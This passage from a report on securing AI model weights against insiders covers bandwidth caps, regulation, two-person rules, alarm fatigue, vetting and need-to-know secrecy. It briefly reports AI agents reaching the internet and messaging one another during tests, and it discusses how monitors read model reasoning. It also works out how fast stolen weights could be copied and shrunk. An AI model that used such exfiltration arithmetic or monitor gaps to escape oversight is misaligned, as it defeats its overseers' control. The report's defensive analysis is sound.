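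SP 800-53 partly fills the gap. One of its optional controls has a system notify named staff of a suspicious event and take action to end it, but the organisation chooses the action and usually looks for the least disruptive one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, adopted after the July incident, is more specific than either document.

Companies can also make access expire. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists limits on session length among an AI lab's controls for privileged accounts. If an administrator forgets to log out on Friday evening, the session then ends automatically instead of staying open all weekend. This would help modestly against people, and perhaps more against AI agents, which can use a forgotten login at any hour.

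### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave that physically can't send data faster than a fixed rate. This cap on outgoing traffic is the only SL5 measure that doesn't depend on staff being alert, and it still works if every alarm fails.

A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits, and network speeds are in bits per second. So:

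time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to transfer. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 93 days. The last column of this table shows how much of the terabyte would be transferred out between 6 p.m. on a Friday and 8 a.m. on the Monday.

| Outgoing speed | Time for one terabyte | Gone by Monday morning |
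|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | All of it |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 per cent |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 3 per cent |

A facility would need a cap below about 36 megabits per second to protect a one-terabyte model over an ordinary weekend, and a lower cap for a holiday weekend. Larger models take proportionally longer to copy, but a thief can shrink the file first by storing the weights with four bits per number instead of 16, as developers often do. This lowers the model's quality somewhat, but it would cut a 93-day copy to about 23 days.

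The draft tells companies to set the cap according to the size of the model and the threat, and lists the exact figure as an open question. The right figure depends a good deal on how quickly a company expects to notice a theft. Ding went undetected for 19 months. In that time, a line running at one megabit per second could have carried about six terabytes, so even a very low cap wouldn't be safe against a patient insider if nobody checked what was using the line. The draft therefore also asks companies to account for the traffic that crosses the boundary.

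A cap that low would also limit legitimate work. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second. If each agent writes 75 words a second, that supports fewer than 300 agents at once, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in its July tests. The draft suggests reducing traffic by, for example, summarising results inside the enclave or removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answer out. But OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so if it were removed, the monitors would have to move inside the enclave as well.

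Data too large for the capped line has to travel on encrypted drives, with "appropriate physical safeguards" that the draft doesn't describe. A company that trains one model at several sites might have to send drives between them every day. The company would need the storage, sign-out sheets and accurate inventory that Los Alamos failed to maintain, although encryption would make a lost drive much less serious.

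Some companies already use weaker versions of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic announced two-party authorisation and controls on outgoing bandwidth as part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it adopted voluntarily. (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3.) Its traffic limits depend on network settings, which can be wrong, and a wrong setting connected Irregular's sandbox to the internet.

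### Six to 12 months for SL3, years for SL5

RAND chose its SL3 controls so that a company could introduce them step by step over six to 12 months. They cover 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders.

The timetable is open to doubt. In May 2024 RAND also thought its first priorities were feasible within a year, including keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and hiring outsiders to attack the company's defences. About two and a half years later, security assessments reportedly still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. Six to 12 months may be a fair estimate of how long the work takes once a company has decided to prioritise it.

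Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for companies to be ready for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. A company would have the buildings, chips and vetted staff it needs to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but wouldn't have to operate at that level all the time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the organisation behind the project, puts the switch at three to six months.

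Building requirements account for much of the wait. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure with no gaps, and the space needs soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. It can't have windows unless a safety code requires them, and it can't contain wireless devices, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. A hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI would break this rule, but the rule could be enforced only if someone found the device. A company can't easily meet these requirements in an office tower it has already leased.

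Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its Red Zones, and nobody outside the company would have to inspect them. A SCIF, by contrast, is accredited by a government official. The draft raises the question of whether internal approval gives any real assurance. Experience at Otis suggests it may not give much, since staff there rated their own enforcement of security at more than eight out of ten shortly after one of them was arrested for leaking.

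The draft has some support from people who would have to carry it out. Its acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, as contributors, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft was written for that stage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 faster, including work on personnel and facilities.

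### What the law requires

Very little of this is compulsory for an AI company. The table separates what is law from what somebody has proposed.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13587 | Federal agencies that handle classified information | In force since 2011 |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, section 1512 | The Pentagon | Law since 18 December 2025 |
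| The same act, section 1513 | The Pentagon, and its AI contractors once it changes its procurement rules | Law since 18 December 2025, with no deadline for the main framework |
| NIST SP 800-239 | No company | Draft; comments closed on 25 September 2026 |
| Senate bill S. 5601 | Large AI contractors, if it passes | In committee in October 2026 |
| RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft | Nobody | Published advice |

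President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning had passed classified files to WikiLeaks. Under the order and the national policy that followed it, each agency with classified information must run an insider threat programme. The agency must put a senior official in charge, train its employees, monitor what individuals do on classified government computers, and assess its own performance. Programme staff must be able to combine computer records with information from other offices, such as personnel files, because some insiders show signs of trouble at work long before they do damage. A separate federal rule places similar duties on contractors that hold classified information.

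The Air Force had such a programme while Teixeira was leaking, but the central office required by law received no report from his squadron that it could act on.

These duties apply only to classified information, which is the larger problem for AI companies. A company with a classified contract needs an insider threat programme for that work. The model weights in its own data centre are usually a trade secret rather than a government secret, so the order doesn't cover them, however much damage their theft would do.

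Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), could eventually close part of this gap. It orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to make its contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, accidental exposure, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have. They would also apply to training data, source code and details of a developer's methods, which makes the law broader than RAND's SL3 controls for weights. But the Pentagon has to weigh the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, and a company's lobbyists could use that clause to argue for weaker requirements.

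The act may not affect contractors for some time. It required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares it with the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and wasn't final until autumn 2025.

Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it requires a policy on risks such as unauthorised access and poisoned data across all the department's AI systems. It therefore matters more than section 1513 for a classified programme in which the government's own staff run the model.

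California's SB 53 applies to developers whether or not they sell to the Pentagon. It requires them to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes. That covers the kind of danger OpenAI faced in July, but the law doesn't specify how many people a company should have on call.

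NIST has started drafting more detailed, voluntary guidance for companies. In the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre's computing environment into zones for computation, storage, access and management, and look for threats that older guidance on supercomputers missed. The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building and the staff, which NIST plans to cover in related work, so it would offer little help with a missing drive or a borrowed badge.

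### A reporting bill in the Senate

Some former officials want Congress to go further. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as quoted by the Free Press Journal. On 29 September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act.

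The bill would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts for AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that had. They would have to report how they vet staff, limit access and guard against insiders, and confirm every 90 days that the information was still correct. The bill doesn't set a minimum security standard. Its guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary, as would the guidance in a similar amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June.

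Rules imposed through Pentagon contracts also don't cover companies without one. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, but left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

The bill's deadlines are its most concrete part. A company would have 72 hours to report an incident that posed an acute risk to national security, such as the theft of model weights. Google took a week to refer Ding's case to the FBI. Vincent gives a seven-day limit for reporting serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model.

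A team had seen agents reach the internet in late May 2026, so under that second deadline the government could, in principle, have learned of OpenAI's problems in early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the seven days begin only when a company finds that a problem is "material". OpenAI recorded no action on the May sighting, so it is doubtful that anyone there would have made that finding.

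## Whether paired staff, alarms and monitoring catch insiders

Two-person rules and alarms work only if the second person is watching and the guards believe the alarm. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from nuclear sites, which have used both for decades, and from studies of employees who sabotaged their employers' computers. AI laboratories differ from these settings, but their staff get bored and trust their colleagues in much the same way.

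### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that a person who checks requests to copy model weights misses a bad one one time in ten. If two people check each request and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But colleagues often miss things for the same reason. They may be reading the same out-of-date form, or both may be tired at the end of a shift. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple formula estimates its effect:

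chance that both miss ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Here p is the chance that one person misses the problem, and b is the share of those misses with a cause that affects both people. The first term covers these shared misses, and the second covers cases where both people miss the problem for separate reasons. If p is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the terms are 0.02 and 0.0064, so both people miss the problem about 2.6 per cent of the time. That is much better than one person's 10 per cent, but more than twice the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

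Extra checkers reduce only the coincidences:

| People checking | Chance that all miss, if misses are unrelated | Chance that all miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

These values of p and b are only examples, and b is hard to measure even for machines. Watson and Edwards noted in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems* (1979) that engineers generally had trouble assessing how much such failures affected nuclear safety systems.

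Criminals can also deliberately make both people in a pair fail together. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Dual authorisation for model weights would have the same weakness if an attacker knew which two people to threaten.

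### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew believed the missiles were unarmed. The Center for Public Integrity, quoting the Washington Post, reports that no one noticed the error for 36 hours.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how it happened. The Air Force was moving disarmed missiles on racks of six, and staff at Minot decided to swap one of the two scheduled racks for another. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used each day. Those documents still listed the original rack, which held its warheads because nobody had prepared it for the flight. Armed and disarmed missiles look the same from outside.

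Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the rack, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the aircrew. The first group did not check properly, and the other three did not follow the procedure. According to the Air Force's account in DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, the bomber's navigator inspected only the rack under the right wing, which was correctly disarmed.

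If each group had missed the warheads one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all four would have failed together once in 10,000 flights. If a fifth of the misses had shared a cause, all four would have failed together about once in 50 flights. The shared causes at Minot were a wrong list and years of shortcuts. The first check was supposed to take 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but the towing crew had got used to hitching up the trailer during it. Staff had once marked disarmed racks with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to sign for the bombers' missiles by serial number. Some crew members did not think the instruction to "verify" the payload meant looking at it.

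A drive full of model weights is like these missiles in that nobody can tell from the outside what it contains. An AI company's approvers are also likely to work from a shared document. If the request wrongly describes a file as test data, a second approver who reads only the request will probably make the same mistake as the first.

### When extra guards make a site less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan had already warned against trusting in numbers. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that this could backfire. His argument has three parts, which Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later turned into a computer simulation:

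- Any new guard may be working for the attackers. Sagan compares this to an aircraft engine, since a spare engine helps if another one stops but is also one more engine that can catch fire and bring down the plane.
- Guards make less effort when they expect a colleague to act, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- People who feel better protected take more risks.

Adding guards can add insider threats. In 1984 the security staff of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, responded to death threats by posting extra personnel at her home, mainly to stop attackers from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them recently added, killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of insider thefts at guarded, non-nuclear sites, in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of the thefts.

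It is harder to say how much shirking matters. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a team of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on the formula chosen. If each new guard instead makes the others 5 per cent less effective than they were, the team's effectiveness rises rapidly to almost 100 per cent. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which version was closer to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported Sagan on disloyal guards and, in part, on shirking, but because it was built from Sagan's own assumptions, it tests his logic more than the behaviour of real guards.

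Even on Sagan's pessimistic figures, two guards are better than one. One guard would stop 75 per cent of attacks. Two guards who each drop to 60 per cent because they rely on each other would together stop 84 per cent, if they failed independently. Without shirking they would stop 94 per cent, so relying on each other removes about half the benefit of adding the second guard. Sagan's argument is therefore a better objection to a fourth or fifth guard than to two-person integrity. Bunn adds that a very small team can't use a two-person rule at all, which was the difficulty with the three-person night crew at Otis.

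### Alarms that nobody believed at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores weapons-grade uranium and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace protesters cut through its fences, set off several alarms and reached the wall of the main uranium store. They hammered on the wall and poured blood on it. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

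These were outsiders, but the guards would have received an insider's alarm on the same equipment. The Energy Department's own investigators set out the failures in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012):

- A fixed camera that covered the place where the protesters got in had been broken for about six months.
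- A guard looked for the cause of the alarm with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow. The protesters appeared in the picture, but he did not notice them.
- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work, because workers often turned up at night without warning.

Managers had accepted the broken cameras because a guard could always go and look instead. That is reasonable for a day or two, but the guards now had every reason to think the alarm was false. Managers also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out how the faults together affected any one area. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

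Accounts of the false alarms differ widely. Bunn and Sagan write that the new detection system produced ten times as many as the old one. Representative Jim Cooper spoke of hundreds a day at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013). The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports an increase of nearly 25 per cent when the system was introduced. In the auditors' data for May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 per cent of all alarms. Most of that period followed the break-in, when the site was already trying to reduce them, so the share may have been higher before.

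Even the lower figures could wear down a guard's attention. If Cooper was right that there were 200 false alarms a day, the guards would have received 730,000 in ten years. A guard who ignored every alarm would have been wrong only a handful of times, perhaps only on 28 July 2012. Experience teaches guards that an alarm usually means an animal or a faulty sensor, so those who ignore alarms are not necessarily lazy. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is hard to cure by telling people to concentrate.

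The new system cost more than $50 million, but to save money the site had kept the old sensors, which did not work well with it. Users had reported almost 200 problems by October 2011, 36 of them critical. The project manager put off dealing with these until after the system was running, and security officials were asked not to raise them at daily meetings.

AI companies face a similar risk during hacking tests, when harmless alerts are common. A company that sends its staff hundreds of harmless alerts should expect them to ignore the next serious one, though there is no public evidence that earlier false alarms influenced OpenAI's decision to let its test continue in June 2026.

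### Forty innocent people and four thieves

Software that looks for suspicious employees faces the same problem, because thieves are rare. Suppose that a company has 4,000 employees, four of whom are stealing secrets. Its software flags 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

- thieves flagged: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 3,996 ≈ 40

Investigators receive about 44 names, and only about one in 12 belongs to a thief, even though the software is very accurate by most standards. If the software makes a fresh judgement every month, it could produce about 480 false flags a year, with still only four thieves to find.

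Applying a second, equally accurate test to the 44 names would leave about three thieves and probably no innocent people. But this works only if the second test relies on independent evidence. An employee who works nights to meet a deadline may look suspicious in both the computer logs and the door records. Asking suspects to explain themselves is a weak second test, as Google found when it accepted Ding's signed statement.

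Nobody knows how many thieves any company has. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, explain that employers often don't report insider attacks because the damage is too small, the evidence is too weak or they fear bad publicity. If a company of 4,000 has one thief instead of four, the same software flags about 44 innocent people for each guilty one.

### What saboteurs' colleagues had noticed

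Keeney and colleagues (2005) worked for the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They studied 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to damage an organisation or harm a person through its computers. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) then examined the 30 cases with enough detail to show how events developed. The first two figures below come from a summary of the 2005 study by PropertyCasualty360 (2005), a trade publication, and the rest come from Moore and colleagues.

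| What the insiders had in common | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved unusually at work beforehand | 80% | 49 cases |
| Planned the attack in advance | 62% | 49 cases |
| Attacked after a setback at work, such as dismissal or demotion | 92% | 49 cases |
| Had already left the organisation | 59% | 49 cases |
| Had worried a supervisor or colleague | 97% | 30 cases |
| Made technical preparations that the employer did not detect | 87% | 30 cases |
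| Took advantage of weak access controls | 93% | 30 cases |

People nearly always noticed that something was wrong with the employee, but seldom noticed technical preparations such as downloading hacking tools and setting up secret accounts. Moore and colleagues concluded that employers often ignored the behaviour they had seen. At Otis, too, colleagues' reports about Teixeira went no further than his squadron.

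The 97 per cent doesn't show how well a warning system would work, because the researchers started from known attacks and worked backwards. They found their cases through news reports, court records and Secret Service files, so they missed insiders whom nobody caught, who may have been better at behaving normally. The signs were also ordinary, such as lateness, mood swings, arguments with colleagues and poor hygiene, and the researchers had no comparison group of innocent employees. If a fifth of innocent staff showed one of these signs in a given year, a company of 4,000 would have about 800 people to investigate. Moore and colleagues warn that their results can't be generalised with any confidence.

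The studies also apply better to sabotage than to theft. Keeney and colleagues excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information, which rules out people like Ding. Most of the saboteurs wanted revenge, and 57 per cent had seemed disgruntled to others. Ding wanted to start a company, and an employee with that plan may seem content and reliable. The findings are therefore more useful to an AI developer worried about someone poisoning its training data than to one worried about someone stealing its model weights.

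### Why clear warnings go nowhere

Bunn and Sagan drew on a 2011 workshop about insiders in fields such as banking, gambling and the military. Their most detailed example of an ignored warning is the case of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had for years defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues, and the FBI had seen his emails to a suspected terrorist.

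His superiors had several reasons to do nothing. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to move to another base, where they would no longer be responsible for him. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed that the other was following his emails. Sagan had described this kind of shirking, though here it came from a misunderstanding rather than laziness.

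Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants before the authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow workers at the plants to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because they were failures, so the guide can't show how often a warning leads somebody to act in time. But it does show that dividing information into compartments, which makes theft harder, can also make a thief harder to recognise because it divides up the warning signs. One manager may know about an employee's debts while another knows about the odd working hours.

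The people who monitor staff also need monitoring. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

### Pairs with different blind spots

The mistake at Minot was discovered at Barksdale, where the crew that unloaded the missiles followed the procedure. That crew belonged to another base and had no part in Minot's shortcuts or its faulty list. One success doesn't prove much, but it fits the common-cause formula. With two checkers, halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the chance that both miss an error from 2.6 to 1.8 per cent. Adding a third checker without changing b cuts the chance that all of them miss it only to 2.1 per cent.

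For an AI company, this means giving the second approver a different source of information. One person could read the request to copy a file while the other inspects the file. Rotating the pairs, which SP 800-53 suggests as a guard against collusion, also keeps an attacker from predicting whose family to threaten. Rotation does less to prevent honest mistakes, because the same form can mislead two people who don't know each other.

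Two copies of the same AI model are close to the worst possible pair of monitors, because they tend to miss the same things. If the second copy misses nine-tenths of what the first misses, adding it lowers a 10 per cent miss rate only to about 9 per cent. A company that uses AI to monitor its staff or its agents would do better to use a model from another developer, or a person, as the second monitor.

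### Testing an alarm by setting it off

The department had inspected Y-12 shortly before the break-in and given it good grades. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general who reviewed the site afterwards, told Congress there had been extensive evidence of trouble at the time. When staff tested security equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal, and missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone.

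Tests of this kind give false confidence. Bunn and Sagan describe a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections revealing it. A more useful test would imitate a thief. For example, an AI company could have a trusted employee try to copy a worthless file the size of a model on a Saturday night, and time how long a person takes to stop the transfer. That would test the software, the on-call rota and the judgement of whoever gets the message. It is also much safer than a mock armed attack on a uranium store, so AI companies have less excuse than nuclear sites for not testing realistically.

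The people being tested must not know about the test in advance. In 2004, Department of Energy (DOE) inspectors reported that managers at Y-12 had been telling guards which buildings the mock attackers would target. The guard company had by then earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in exercises. After the 2012 break-in at Y-12, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector had found the next day's written test for guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle.

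Repairing alarms matters as much as testing them. Y-12 later cleared its repair backlog, set a 24-hour limit for repairing critical equipment and put the guards and cameras under one contractor, according to Oak Ridge Today. Y-12 also reported far fewer false alarms. Broken or oversensitive alarms are particularly useful to insiders, who know about them. At one Russian nuclear institute, staff turned off the better of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door triggered it, so any employee who wanted to steal uranium knew when detection would be weaker.

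### Fewer people to watch

Narrower access reduces the number of people a company has to monitor. If only 400 of the 4,000 employees could reach the secrets, the same software would flag four or five people instead of 44. Assuming that thieves were spread evenly through the company, still only one in 12 of those flagged would be a thief. But investigators could examine five people properly, and most would-be thieves could not reach the secrets. The assumption of an even spread may be too optimistic, because a determined thief will try to join the 400.

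The CERT cases support this approach better than they support watching for odd behaviour, since 93 per cent of the saboteurs in the smaller sample exploited weak access controls. Some used computers that colleagues had left logged in. But the evidence is indirect, and Moore and colleagues admit that they learned much more about what employers should not do than about what works.

Most of the saboteurs attacked after they had left, so closing the accounts of people who leave is the obvious first step. But three-quarters of those in the smaller sample had created a way into the system that their employer did not know about and so could not close.

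## What strict access rules cost research, hiring and safety reporting

Giving fewer people access to secrets is one of the better-supported defences against insiders, but it slows research and makes hiring harder. It can also leave staff unaware of a danger because nobody was allowed to tell them. This last problem may be the most serious for AI companies, since safety reviewers need some of the facts these companies guard most closely.

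### How much speed security costs

Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that speed matters more to them than protection even from America's greatest adversaries, The Indian Express reported. He was describing their priorities, not defending them, but there is a real argument for speed. A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, and the most advanced model may then belong to a less careful developer. Delays could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

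Both companies have kept a fairly open research culture, partly to attract people from universities, where researchers discuss their work freely. That openness also carries a security risk. In late October 2026, a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

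There is little public evidence on how much strict security slows AI research. By October 2026, Anthropic had only recently built prototype environments to measure this. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues shows where delays would occur. Its secure network is air-gapped, so new datasets and software from outside have to wait in a staging area while a program screens them for hidden attacks. A person then reviews some or all of what the program flags. Nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably, so a company has to choose between letting some through and making researchers wait. Under the standard, training one model across several sites may also become impossible.

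Safety research would suffer too. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to the weights. The draft's ban on unsigned code would seriously hinder them, because much of their work consists of running a small experiment, looking at the result and trying another.

The main reply to the argument for speed is that a theft can shrink a company's lead by more than the delay does. Suppose that a company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival and that strict security makes its research 20 per cent slower. Over a year, the slowdown takes 2.4 months off its lead, whereas a theft of its weights and methods could erase all eight. On this measure, the security is worth having if it cuts the chance of such a theft that year by more than 30 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 8). If it made research only 5 per cent slower, the threshold would be 7.5 points.

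These figures are invented, and they depend on the rival being able to use everything it steals. They also leave out domestic competitors, who gain 2.4 months whether or not a theft would have happened. A law requiring the same security of every American developer would remove that disadvantage, but not the one against foreign developers.

### Vetting researchers born abroad

American AI research depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

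Only American citizens can normally get a US security clearance, so a fully classified AI project would exclude many of these people. A company's own vetting doesn't have to exclude them, but it would be harder on them. An investigator in California can't easily confirm the record of someone who grew up in Beijing, and the Chinese state could pressure the applicant through relatives there, which the applicant can do nothing about. Thiergart and colleagues don't say which checks on non-citizens, or on staff in foreign offices, would be equivalent to those on Americans.

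The law also limits what a private employer can do:

- Civil rights law forbids most employers to reject people because of their national origin, and immigration law generally forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. There are exceptions where the government imposes a security requirement, but a company's private scale of trust isn't one.
- An employer may ask whether applicants have the right to work in the United States. It is riskier to ask where their parents were born, which the government's clearance form does, because a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of discrimination.
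- The government form asks about some mental health history. A private employer generally can't ask about this before making a job offer.
- Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, which officials planned for everyone with access to the vault at Los Alamos in 2000. The exceptions are narrow.

Thiergart and colleagues add that California and Illinois laws on background reports, personal data and biometric records such as fingerprints may make it infeasible to monitor staff there as closely as they propose. This is a major limitation because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

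They call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Government investigators can check a name against intelligence files that companies may not see. But classified contracts would probably also impose the citizenship rule, which could exclude much of the workforce.

Handling a suspicion badly can hurt recruitment, as had already happened at Los Alamos. In December 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American in the division that later lost the two hard drives, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised for his treatment, and some Asian American academics urged colleagues to boycott the weapons laboratories.

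Foreign ties still matter, because recruiters use them. Ding met his investors in Beijing, and prosecutors say a Saudi royal urged Alfozan to join a venture in Saudi Arabia. But Snowden, Teixeira and Hanssen were all American citizens with clearances. A company would probably learn more by asking everyone with access to the model weights about outside job offers than by asking some of them where they were born.

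### What workers at Oak Ridge had not been told

In his lecture "Los Alamos from Below", the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy can hide a hazard. During the Second World War, Los Alamos designed the atomic bomb while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium for it. The army told most people at Oak Ridge as little as possible about the plants' purpose. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

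The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. But its officers there did not know that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. By modern figures, a bare sphere of the purified metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram can be enough in water. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though the plant would not have exploded like a bomb.

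Feynman and his colleagues calculated how much material could safely come together, and he went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. An officer hesitated to let the staff hear them. Feynman replied, as Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the danger. The officer thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman told this story some 30 years later and was a practised storyteller, so he may have embellished the details.

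The staff needed to know about neutrons and water to store uranium safely, but not how to build a bomb. Safe storage was part of their job, so the army had applied its own need-to-know rule too narrowly. An AI company could likewise ask what the engineer who runs a software download service needs to know to do the job. That engineer may have no reason to see a model's weights, but does need to know that agents might use the service to send one another messages.

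A hazard is harder to report without revealing a secret when the same information is both. For example, a model's architecture, its internal design, can be very valuable to a competitor and can also determine whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had warned colleagues that possible new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

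In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that outsider to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called them into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. It confirmed the three dismissals on 1 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Its security staff had found the recorder in the executive conference room the day before, though no public information links the recorder to the dismissals.

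OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They also said OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

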